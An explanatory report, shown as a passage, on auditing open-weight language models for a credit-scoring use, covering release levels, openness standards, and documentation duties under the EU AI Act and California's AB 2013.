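# Auditing open-weight AI models for regulators: documentation, validation and explanation

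## What is an open-weight model, and what else can be released with it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the parameters set during training, anyone can download and run on their own machines. The usual alternative is a model that stays on its developer's servers, where customers use it over the internet, as with ChatGPT. Banks, hospitals and public bodies like open-weight language models because they can keep their data in house and adapt the model to their own work. These organisations also answer to regulators, who want to know what a system consists of, whether it works and why it gave a particular result. What an organisation can show regulators depends partly on what the developer released besides the weights, which varies widely.

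### How training sets the weights

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, which sets how many layers it has and what each layer computes. The weights are the stored numbers that the layers use. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at the common size of two bytes each, takes up about 64 gigabytes. Nobody chose these numbers by hand, and none of them is labelled. Forrester, a consultancy, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model "thinks", which is fair if "thinks" isn't taken literally.

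In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights, feeds in a stretch of text and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that in fact came next. The error to be reduced is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position t. The error is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts it a small step that way. After trillions of tokens the result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows requests poorly. Post-training makes it usable. Developers typically train the base model on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which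 rewards answers that pass some check.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit research institute, trained a model with 32 billion weights. Ai2 pretrained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens. It then ran two parallel rounds of "midtraining", each on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the two sets of weights. Another 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents, and post-training followed. Different choices at any of these stages would have produced different weights. The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

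Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same small steps as the original training and produces a new set of weights.

Suppose a consumer lender active in the EU and the United States downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. It fine-tunes the model on 40,000 of its past loan applications and uses the result to recommend approval or refusal of new ones. The lender is invented, but its model is ordinary, close to Olmo 3 in size and training data. If an application averages 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning set contains 40 million tokens, or one for every 150,000 in pretraining. The lender can keep a complete record of the fine-tuning, but for all earlier training it relies on what the developer chose to publish.

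### The parts of a release

To run the model, the lender needs the weights, the architecture and the inference code, which is the software that feeds text through the model and collects the output. A technical report describes how the developer built and tested the model. It often comes with two shorter documents: a model card, which summarizes the model's uses, test results and limits, and a data card, which does the same for a dataset.

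A developer can also release the training data, the code that collected and cleaned it, and the training code with its settings, such as the step size and the order of the stages. "Training data" can mean the pool of cleaned text that the developer drew from or the mix selected from that pool. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pretraining pool of about 9 trillion tokens and a mix of roughly 6 trillion, in which some documents may appear more than once. An auditor needs the mix to know what went into the model, and can compare it with the pool to see which available texts the developer left out.

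Developers can also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and logs, which record how the error and other measurements changed. Checkpoints let an outsider compare the model before and after a given stage. For example, the Swiss model family Apertus, built by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has a separate download for the weights after each main step of post-training, so an outsider can trace a change in behaviour to a particular step. Finally, developers can release their evaluation code, the software they used to obtain their published test scores. Without it, small differences in how the questions are presented can make a score hard to reproduce.

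### Three levels of release

These parts could combine in many ways, but most releases fall near one of three levels.

A weights-only release includes the weights, the architecture and enough code to run the model, perhaps with a model card. Meta released Llama 4 this way in 2025, with a model card and an announcement instead of a full technical report. The French company Mistral has released several models in much the same way. Forrester counts both among the model families whose developers claim openness, and cautions that weights are only part of what a business needs to see.

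A model with a described recipe comes with a technical report that covers the training stages, the broad kinds of data, the token totals and some of the settings. Outsiders can read about the data but cannot inspect the data itself. Alibaba's Qwen 3 is an example. Because its token total is public, Ettinger and colleagues could work out that Olmo 3 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen 3's 32-billion-weight version. They also class Qwen 3 with the models whose pretraining and midtraining data remain undisclosed, and they note that Alibaba released no base model at that size, so outsiders cannot examine the model as it was before post-training. Google's Gemma 4, from 2026, is another example. Its developers have published enough for Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) to describe, in *Apertus 1.5*, how the 12-billion-weight version takes in images and sound.

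These two levels are hard to separate, since nearly every model card has a few lines about training. A fully open release is much easier to distinguish because it includes the weights, training data, training code and recipe, and usually intermediate checkpoints. The newest example is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. It consists of five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with data, code and evaluation results. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps. Olmicro is a research tool and too small for the lender's purpose. Ai2 also released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model with 7 billion weights, in March 2026. For the 32-billion size, the lender would have to use the older Olmo 3.1, which Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement dates to December 2025.

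Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026 with 8 and 70 billion weights, is the other major current case. Xu and colleagues divide full openness into weights, data, code, recipes and "values", meaning the published charter that guided the later stages of training. They list every training dataset with its version and licence. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), an announcement by the service that hosts the model, also lists training logs as part of the release. Some of this material was not available at launch. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* model card listed the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints as due in "the coming weeks", and the report appeared in October. A lender that downloaded the weights in July would have had incomplete documentation for some months. The same card recommends fetching new weights every six months, because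 the developers update their filters in response to deletion requests, so the documentation has to state which version it describes.

Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and that the strongest open releases usually lack data, code and recipes. At the lender's model size, the gap was modest at the end of 2025. In the Olmo team's own comparison, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 86.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Qwen 3 32B scored 88.8, while Olmo was slightly ahead on several mathematics tests. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5, which that comparison doesn't include. The lender might reasonably accept a slightly weaker model in return for a fuller record.

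The three levels are a convenient simplification. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to placing models on a single line from closed to open, because a developer can release or withhold each component separately. They propose a matrix instead. The European Open Source AI Index works in roughly this way. Its entry for the first Apertus release rates the weights, training code, code documentation, model card and datasheet separately, and marks the peer-reviewed paper as missing. For an audit, the matrix is more useful than the levels because an auditor needs particular components.

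### The Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework

Many developers call their weights "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than weights. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, starts from the freedoms to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. For ordinary software, these freedoms require the source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to make changes. The OSI holds that weights are not the equivalent for a model, because they permit fine-tuning but leave out most of what someone would need to rebuild the model differently. The Definition therefore requires the weights, the code for training and for processing the data, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially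 equivalent system.

The Definition does not always require the data, mainly for legal reasons. A developer may be allowed to train on copyrighted text but not to distribute copies of it, and privacy law restricts the sharing of medical or financial records. If the Definition required every dataset, no model trained on hospital records could qualify. The lender could not simply publish its 40,000 applications either, because they contain incomes, debts and addresses. It could instead state how many there are, which years and loan products they cover, which ones it excluded and how it cleaned the rest.

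Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, is stricter and argues that a model without published data should not be called open. His example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train many image models. Because it was public, outsiders could audit the training material of all those models at once. The OSI's compromise is also hard to apply. When the dataset is missing, a reviewer has to judge from the other documents whether the data requirement is met, and the OSI acknowledges in its checklist that how to do this needs further research. A good description of the data may be enough for someone who wants to modify a model, but it is less useful to an auditor, who cannot search it for a particular document. The checklist also makes evaluation code, evaluation results and the model card optional, so a model can satisfy the Definition without any published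 evidence of how well it performs.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) grades releases rather than classing them simply as open or closed. It distinguishes completeness, which is how many of the parts from a model's development the developer has made available, from openness, which is whether each part has a licence that lets others use, change and share it. The paper reports that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. It does not call the language model BLOOM open, because BLOOM's licence restricts what people may do with it.

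The framework, as set out in slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, has 17 components and three cumulative classes. The lowest, Class III (Open Model), requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data. Class I (Open Science) adds the datasets, the data-processing code, the intermediate checkpoints and a research paper. According to the slides, only Class I permits "end to end analysis and auditing". A weights-only release with no technical report or data card does not qualify even for Class III.

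The table compares typical releases at the three levels with the two standards. Its last column gives the lowest class in which the framework requires each part.

| Part | Weights only | Described recipe | Fully open | OSI Definition | Framework class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | yes | yes | required | III |
| Architecture | yes | yes | yes | required | III |
| Inference code | usually | usually | yes | required | II |
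| Technical report | no | yes | yes | can help meet the data requirement | III |
| Training data | no | described | yes | data or detailed information | I |
| Data-processing code | no | rarely | yes | required | I |
| Training code and settings | no | some settings, in prose | yes | required | II |
| Checkpoints | no | rarely | usually | optional | I |
| Logs | no | no | often | not listed | not listed |
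| Evaluation code | rarely | sometimes | yes | optional | II |

A high openness class is evidence about availability and licences, but not about whether the data card is accurate or the model assesses loans well.

### Documenting, validating, explaining and interpreting

Discussions of AI transparency often run together four activities that the lender will have to keep apart.

Documenting a model means recording what it is and how people made it, including the data, settings, versions and test results. Which documents the law requires, and from whom, is a separate question. Validating a model means gathering evidence that it is fit for one stated use. For example, the lender could keep some of its past applications out of fine-tuning, run the model on them, and compare its recommendations with what the borrowers repaid. The benchmark scores in a technical report cannot replace this evidence.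 Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo with Qwen on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and similar subjects, and a difference of a few points on those tests has no known bearing on which model would sort loan applicants better.

Explaining means telling a particular person, for a particular purpose, why the system gave a result. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that her existing debts were too high for her income. An explanation can be clear but wrong, so researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely it matches what actually produced the output. If the lender asked the model to explain a refusal, it would get a fluent paragraph that might not be faithful.

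Interpreting a model means explaining the computation inside it. Someone who had interpreted the lender's model could identify the internal quantities that represent an applicant's debts and show how they raise the probability of a refusal. With conventional software, reading the source code goes a long way towards such an explanation, because the source code is the procedure that the machine follows. Training code is different because it is the procedure that produced the weights, and the model uses those weights to compute its loan recommendation.

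Success at one of these activities does not guarantee success at the others. Apertus has some of the fullest documentation of any large model, yet *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that it reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. Conversely, the lender can test a weights-only model on its held-back applications while knowing almost nothing about the pretraining data. Fuller release mostly helps in finding where a fault came from. *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes what each additional release lets outsiders check. With the model alone, they can check for bias in specific cases. With the training data as well, they can check whether the data represent the population. If the developer has also documented how it built the dataset, they can look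 for bias in how people collected, labelled and processed the data.

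## Which documents does the law require, and who must write them?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the paperwork among several roles. The model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into many systems, and places it on the EU market. The system provider builds a model into an AI system for a given purpose and is responsible for that system. The deployer uses an AI system in its own work. The lender is both system provider and deployer because it builds a loan-assessment system and then uses it. The developer of the model it downloaded is the model provider.

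The Act's drafters expected information to pass down this chain because a company building on someone else's model must understand it well to integrate it and to meet its own legal duties (Recital 101 of the preamble). Open-weight models fit this scheme badly because an exemption for open-source releases removes the requirement to provide the documents that a system provider would most want. The table lists what the Act requires. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

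| Document | Where in the Act | Author | Reader | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | model provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request | yes |
| Information for those who build on the model | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | model provider | system providers | yes |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | model provider | mainly the provider itself | no |
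| Summary of training data | Article 53(1)(d) | model provider | the public | no |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Article 11, Annex IV | system provider | national authorities | no |
| Agreement with suppliers | Article 25(4) | system provider and supplier | each other | not for general-purpose models |

### What the model provider writes

The Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a rough test of which models are general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A standard approximation for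 the training compute C of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight to run through the model and about four more to work out the adjustments. The lender's base model, with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eleven times the threshold.

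Its developer is therefore a model provider if it supplied the model "in the course of a commercial activity". A free release can be commercial, but whether a non-profit such as Ai2 supplies Olmo commercially must be assessed case by case. If it doesn't, the law requires none of these documents from it.

Article 53 (in the European Commission's online text, which includes the July 2026 amendments) sets out the model provider's duties. The technical documentation must follow Annex XI. It must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, and the training process, including the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. For the data, the provider must state the type, origin and number of data points, how it obtained, selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. It must also state the computing resources,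 training time and energy use. Annex XI requires at least this information, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the file may be shorter for some models. The authorities that receive the file must keep it confidential, and the lender has no right to see it.

The lender's document is the shorter one in Annex XII. It describes the tasks the model is for, the systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture, the maximum length of input and output, and the tools needed for integration. It also covers the type and origin of the data and how it was curated. Only Annex XI includes the number of data points, the search for biases and the reasons for design choices. Annex XII doesn't list test results either, but Article 53 separately requires information that gives system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities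 and limitations. A model provider could hardly meet that requirement without reporting some tests. It may withhold trade secrets, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to supply the rest without waiting for a request.

Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form. Signatories commit to recording at least the information on the form and keeping it up to date. The chapter doesn't apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption.

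The provider must also have a copyright policy, which has the narrower purpose of complying with EU copyright law, and in particular of detecting and respecting copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The training-data summary is the only one of the documents that the provider must always publish. According to a separate European Commission FAQ on the template for it, the summary includes descriptions of public and private datasets and a list of all large public ones. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* adds that the provider must post the summary on its official website and wherever it distributes the model, by the time the model reaches the EU market. The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders find out what kinds of content went into a model and how much. A lender might learn from the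 summary that the developer used a particular web archive, but would learn little about whether the archive's text could distort a judgement about a loan applicant.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts the provider of an open-source model from writing the Annex XI file and the Annex XII information. A provider outside the EU also need not appoint a representative in the Union, as would usually be required. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Under the guidelines, the usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building the model into a system.

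None of these conditions concerns the training data, the training code or the recipe. A weights-only release with a decent model card can meet them, though it falls well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. The exemption therefore hurts the lender most when the developer has published least. If the developer released only weights and a model card, the lender has no legal right to information about the data beyond the public summary.

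The Commission considers that a licence fails the condition if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, requires one from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. But the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. BLOOM might therefore qualify under the Act, even though White and colleagues refuse to call it open because of its use restrictions.

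The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. The guidelines treat the following as monetisation:

- charging commercial users while academics use the model free
- making users buy support in order to get access
- hosting the model only on the provider's own site, behind a payment or alongside paid advertising
- collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless this serves only the model's security

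A developer can sell optional support or premium versions without losing the exemption, as long as the model itself stays freely usable. A lender could therefore buy support from an exempt model's developer and still have no right to Annex XII information, unless the support contract grants it.

The argument for the exemption is that open models help research and innovation and are already transparent. The preamble treats a model as highly transparent once its weights, architecture and usage information are public. But the Commission's guidelines still require a copyright policy and a data summary for open models, because an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Annex XI and Annex XII also cover training data, so the same reasoning would support keeping at least their training-data requirements for open models. Lawmakers seem to have wanted to protect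 copyright holders, who kept their source of information, while companies that build on open models have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

A model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers that the most advanced models may pose, gets no exemption. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 32 billion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 52 trillion tokens. The 32-billion version of Qwen 3, trained on roughly six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The provider of a model above it may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have dealt with the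 risk.

Providers of systemic-risk models must produce all the ordinary documents, whatever the licence, and must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing in the Annex XI file. A lender can therefore expect stronger legal backing for its information requests if it picks a very large open-weight model than if it picks a mid-sized one, although a mid-sized model is more sensible for reading loan applications.

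### Does fine-tuning make the lender a model provider?

Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, but in the Commission's view the lender has made a new model, and taken on the Article 53 duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

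If the lender trains on its 40 million tokens of loan applications three times, which is a normal number of passes, the model processes 120 million tokens:

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 0.002% of the compute used to train the base model. To reach a third of that compute, the lender would have to fine-tune on 2 trillion tokens, equivalent to 50,000 passes through its applications.

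A lender that used a weights-only model might not know or be able to estimate the original model's training compute. In that case, for a model without systemic risk, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the 10²³ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The lender would have used less than a thousandth of that. Even a company that exceeded the cutoff would only have to document its own modification, including any new training data, not the model's whole history.

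The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models unequally. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed on one task. The lender's fine-tuning may well determine how the model treats an applicant with irregular income, even though it is a tiny fraction of the training. The Act deals with that influence through its rules for systems.

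Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the use of its model in the Union, but the lender's American office downloads the model and its European office puts it into service. According to the guidelines, the lender then becomes the provider of the model, with no threshold to meet. It would have to produce the Article 53 documents for a training run in which it had no part. This applies even if the lender uses the model only internally, because the Commission regards internal use that affects people's rights in the EU as placing the model on the market.

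### What the lender writes as system provider

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. The lender's system stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. Using an open model does not exempt the system either. The Act excludes some open-source systems from its scope, but *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, by Latham & Watkins, points out that this exclusion does not cover high-risk systems.

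Under Article 11, the lender must write technical documentation before it puts the system into service and keep it current. The file must show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, version, hardware and general logic, and the main design choices with their rationale. The lender must describe its test data and accuracy measures, give the accuracy for specific groups of people, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The file must also cover risk management, cybersecurity, monitoring after launch, and human oversight, which has its own rules in Articles 13 and 14. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up.

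The Annex is less clear about the downloaded model. The description of development must cover any use of other companies' pre-trained systems or tools "where relevant", including what the system provider did with them and what it changed. The lender could satisfy this by naming the model and its version and describing the fine-tuning. A later item requires datasheets, again "where relevant", on the training methods and training data, including the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning. This could be read to cover only the 40,000 loan applications, or also the 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which nobody can describe from the weights alone.

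The wording on pre-trained components supports the narrow reading, because it covers what the system provider did with the component, not how someone else made it. The broad reading would also rule out most open-weight models for high-risk uses, a ban the Act nowhere states. A supervisor could still argue that Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance, and that bias from pretraining can also affect loan decisions. The lender would be unwise to rely on "where relevant" without recording why it considers the pretraining data irrelevant.

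Article 10 raises the same difficulty. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases and record where they came from and how it prepared them. The lender can do this for its own loan applications. It would notice, for instance, that it has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, so it can learn little from them about those it refused. But it cannot examine another developer's pretraining data unless that developer released them. The Commission must issue guidelines on how Articles 8 to 15 apply, and these would be the natural place to resolve the difficulty.

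Testing for bias sometimes requires sensitive data. The lender, for example, cannot easily test whether its model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing each applicant's ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, moves the permission to process such data from Article 10 into a new Article 4a. It extends the permission, previously limited to providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Under one of the permission's strict conditions, the lender must also document why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have been enough.

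Article 25(4) could fill the gaps in the lender's file. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a component to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus explicitly added AI models to the list of components. Article 25(4) has its own exception for suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, but only for components "other than general-purpose AI models". Those words would have no purpose unless lawmakers meant the duty to cover open general-purpose models.

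Article 25(4) is hard to reconcile with Article 53(2). A developer of an open-weight model need not write any information for system providers, yet it must apparently agree in writing with each provider of a high-risk system on what information that provider needs. Most developers do not know who has downloaded their weights. The licence is the only written agreement between the developer and the lender, and common open-source licences offer the software "as is", with no promise of help. A licence and a good technical report together arguably meet the requirement, but Article 25 doesn't settle the point. The Omnibus also added Article 25(4) to the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It would be prudent for the lender to send the developer a list of questions, keep the reply, and treat a refusal as a reason to consider another model.

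If the lender had instead bought a finished general-purpose assistant and used it for credit assessment, Article 25(1) would make the lender the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(2) would then require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that no one is to turn its product into a high-risk system. These provisions cover AI systems, so they do not help someone who has downloaded a model on its own.

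No outside body has to approve the lender's file before launch. Among the Act's high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve an independent assessment body, according to the Omnibus. The lender keeps the file until an authority asks for it. The market supervisor can ask for it, and equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through the supervisor if they need it for their work.

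### Dates and enforcement

The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba and Meta released Qwen 3 and Llama 4 in April 2025, so a lender using either could still be waiting for the training-data summary. Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 1.5 came later, so their providers have no grace period, to the extent that the Act covers these models.

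The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Articles 10, 11 and 25 fall under the new dates, so the lender does not yet have to produce an Annex IV file or a supplier agreement.

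The high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so if the lender launches in early 2027 and leaves the design alone, it stays outside them. Replacing the base model with a different one would probably count as a significant change. A routine update, such as a move to a newer version of the same model, is harder to judge.

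Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the guidelines, it can also have a model recalled from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers.

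Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers that the Office expects them to have already drafted their documentation. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports over 30 recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. Exempt open-source providers still have a duty on only one of these subjects, copyright.

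The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and the Act lets these companies file complaints against model providers. The lender could complain about a missing data summary, but not about missing Annex XII information if the exemption applied, because the developer would have broken no rule by leaving it out.

The lender answers to national authorities. The AI Office supervises a system directly only in limited cases, chiefly where the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. If a national authority needs more information about the base model than the lender's file contains, it can ask the AI Office to request it from the model's developer. Even an exempt developer must cooperate, but it may have no Annex XI file to send.

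### A comparison with California

California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less documentation than the AI Act. A developer that offers a generative AI system to the public in the state must post on its website a high-level summary of the system's training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it collected them. The law does not require documentation of design or testing and, as enacted, sets no specific fine.

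California's AB 2013 is stricter than the EU rules in that it has no exemption for open-source models and no compute threshold. A company that substantially modifies a system counts as a developer, and fine-tuning can qualify as substantial modification. The 0.002% figure that keeps the lender outside Article 53 would therefore not matter in California. The lender's loan-assessment system is probably outside AB 2013 because only its own staff use it. If the lender used the same fine-tuned model in a chatbot for customers, it would probably have to publish a summary covering both its loan applications and the original developer's pretraining data.

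## How much of the required documentation can a published training recipe supply?

Even the fullest release leaves gaps in the file the lender must write as a system provider. A developer can publish everything it did to build the model, but it cannot describe a loan-assessment system that someone else built later, and it often leaves out the reasons for its own choices. The table covers ten entries in this file, and each kind of release adds to the one on its left.

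| Entry | Weights alone allow | A described recipe adds | A fully open release adds | Only the lender can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | the full plan of layers and sizes | reasons for some features | the training code | how the model fits into the loan system |
| Design choices and reasons | the choices visible in the architecture | the main training choices, a few reasons | every setting, some comparison experiments | why it chose this model, or any language model |
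| Data origin and selection | almost nothing | broad sources, token totals | the texts and the filtering code | which applications it used and left out |
| Labelling | nothing | an outline of how the developer made example answers | the example answers themselves | what counts as a good loan decision |
| Compute | the number of weights | the number of tokens, and so an estimate | hardware, running time, logs | compute for fine-tuning |
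| Test results | any test the lender runs itself | the developer's scores | code to repeat them, data to check for leaked questions | accuracy on loan applications |
| Known limits | those that testing reveals | the developer's general warnings | gaps in the data that may explain a limit | limits for its own applicants and products |
| Bias checks | tests of the model's outputs | the developer's benchmark results | inspection of the data for skewed sources | results for its own applicants, by group |
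| Changes made | a comparison of two sets of weights | an outline of the developer's stages | checkpoints between stages | fine-tuning record, instructions, compression |
| Human oversight | nothing | nothing | nothing | the whole entry |

Architecture and compute are easy to document. The lender can copy the architecture from the configuration file that comes with the weights. To estimate compute, it also needs the number of training tokens. A published recipe usually includes that number, but a weights-only release may not.

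### The reasons for design choices

A recipe might state that a filter removed all web pages below a certain quality score. It would rarely explain why the developer chose that cutoff or whose writing the filter removed. This could matter to the lender, because applicants often explain a gap in their income in a few informal sentences, and a model trained on little informal writing may misread them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that disclosure laws like those of the EU and California won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden.

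The Olmo 3 technical report justifies its data choices better than most. To choose the pretraining mix, the team trained many small models on different mixes, used the results to predict test performance for any mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted performance. The lender could cite this in its file as a reason supported by an experiment. But none of the tests concerned lending, so the experiment is not evidence that the mix suits credit assessment.

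Developers probably never write down some of their reasons for training decisions. They may keep a setting because it worked for the previous model, or stop training because their time on the cluster ran out.

The lender must also justify its own design choices. The biggest was to use a language model instead of a conventional scorecard with 20 variables, which would be far easier to document, and the lender can't take its justification for that from any model release.

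### Data and labels

The lender can't learn the origin of the pretraining data from the weights. The model's answers about that data would be generated text, no more reliable than its other output.

Apertus shows how much a developer can record. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the first version on about 15 trillion tokens of openly available text. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to list crawlers that may not collect their pages. The Apertus team applied these opt-outs retroactively, so if an owner had recently blocked AI crawlers, it also dropped pages collected from the site years before. The team also filtered out text with restrictive licences, toxic text and personal information.

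The team also used the "Goldfish" training objective to make the model less likely to repeat its training text word for word. This objective leaves a small share of the tokens in each text out of the prediction error that training reduces. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so if it starts to recite the passage, it tends to go wrong at the first omitted token.

The report explains the reasons for these steps, and this information helps with the two duties that the AI Act imposes even on open-source models, the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A weights-only release includes no record of the steps. The lender could use the report to show that its supplier took opt-outs seriously, but not that the remaining text gives a fair picture of borrowers, because the filters were not designed for that. Opt-outs may also skew the data in a new way, because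 news publishers are especially likely to block AI crawlers.

There is less labelling to document for the base model, because labels are used only in post-training. Ai2 released Olmo 3's post-training data, including pairs of better and worse answers, as a dataset called Dolci. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, mentioned the dataset when it ranked the Olmo family first in its new openness index.

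Even this record doesn't trace every influence on the model. For one stage of post-training, the Olmo team took the "better" answers from Qwen 3 32B and the "worse" ones from a much smaller Qwen model. An auditor can read all of these answers but can't find out which data shaped the Qwen models, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed it. A lender that chose Olmo for its complete documentation would still have to report this gap.

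The lender's own labels probably matter more. If the lender labels each past application with the loan officer's decision, the fine-tuned model will imitate those decisions, including any prejudice in them. If it uses repayment instead, it has to define a bad loan, perhaps as one that fell 90 days behind within two years, and it can label only the applications it approved. The file should state which label the lender used and why.

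### Tests, limits and bias

Anyone with the weights can run new tests, so the documentation's test results depend less on the recipe than most other entries do. For this entry, the recipe is useful mainly for judging the developer's own scores. A high score means little if the training data included the test questions, and an outsider can check for that only if the developer has released the data.

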